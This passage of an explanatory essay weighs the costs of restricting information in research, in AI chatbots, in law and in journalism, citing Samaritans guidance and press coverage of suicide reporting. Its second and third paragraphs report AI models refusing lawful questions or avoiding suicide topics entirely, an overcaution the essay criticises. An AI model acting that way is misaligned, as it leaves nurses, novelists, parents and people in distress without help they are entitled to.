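In research, withholding details makes it harder for other scientists to check a result or build on it, as the dispute over the toxin showed. Restricting access to trusted users favours people at well-known institutions, and someone has to decide whom to trust. Researchers whose careers depend on publication may avoid a subject if they expect a long review.

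Refusals by AI models affect many more people. Someone who asks about suicide may be a nurse, a novelist, a worried parent or a person who wants to talk about the past. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) says that people in Britain often turn to chatbots because of long waits for treatment, so a model that avoids the subject entirely leaves some people with nowhere else to go. Detecting distress reduces privacy, because a system has to examine intimate messages, often without the legal protections that cover medical records. OpenAI cited privacy in 2025 as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

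Legal limits on speech can be narrower than company policies. Under Section 842(p), the American law on bomb-making instructions, liability depends on what the speaker intends or knows, but a company can refuse a lawful question from someone with no bad purpose. Such a refusal is not a government ban, and the user can often look elsewhere, but refusals matter more as people come to rely on a few chatbots for most of what they look up.

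For journalists, safeguards can restrict stories that the public has good reason to read. A celebrity's death is news, an inquest may reveal failures of care, and a lawsuit may depend on exactly what a chatbot told a teenager. Samaritans calls its guidelines advisory and says they are not meant to limit press freedom. Britain's press regulator circulated an earlier version in 2020 but did not endorse the advice to keep suicides off front pages, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *‘Don’t splash on suicides’, mental health charity urges editors*. Leaving out the method seldom spoils a story, but moving the story off the front page loses readers. That may be one reason guidelines have changed what journalists write about methods more than where editors put the story.
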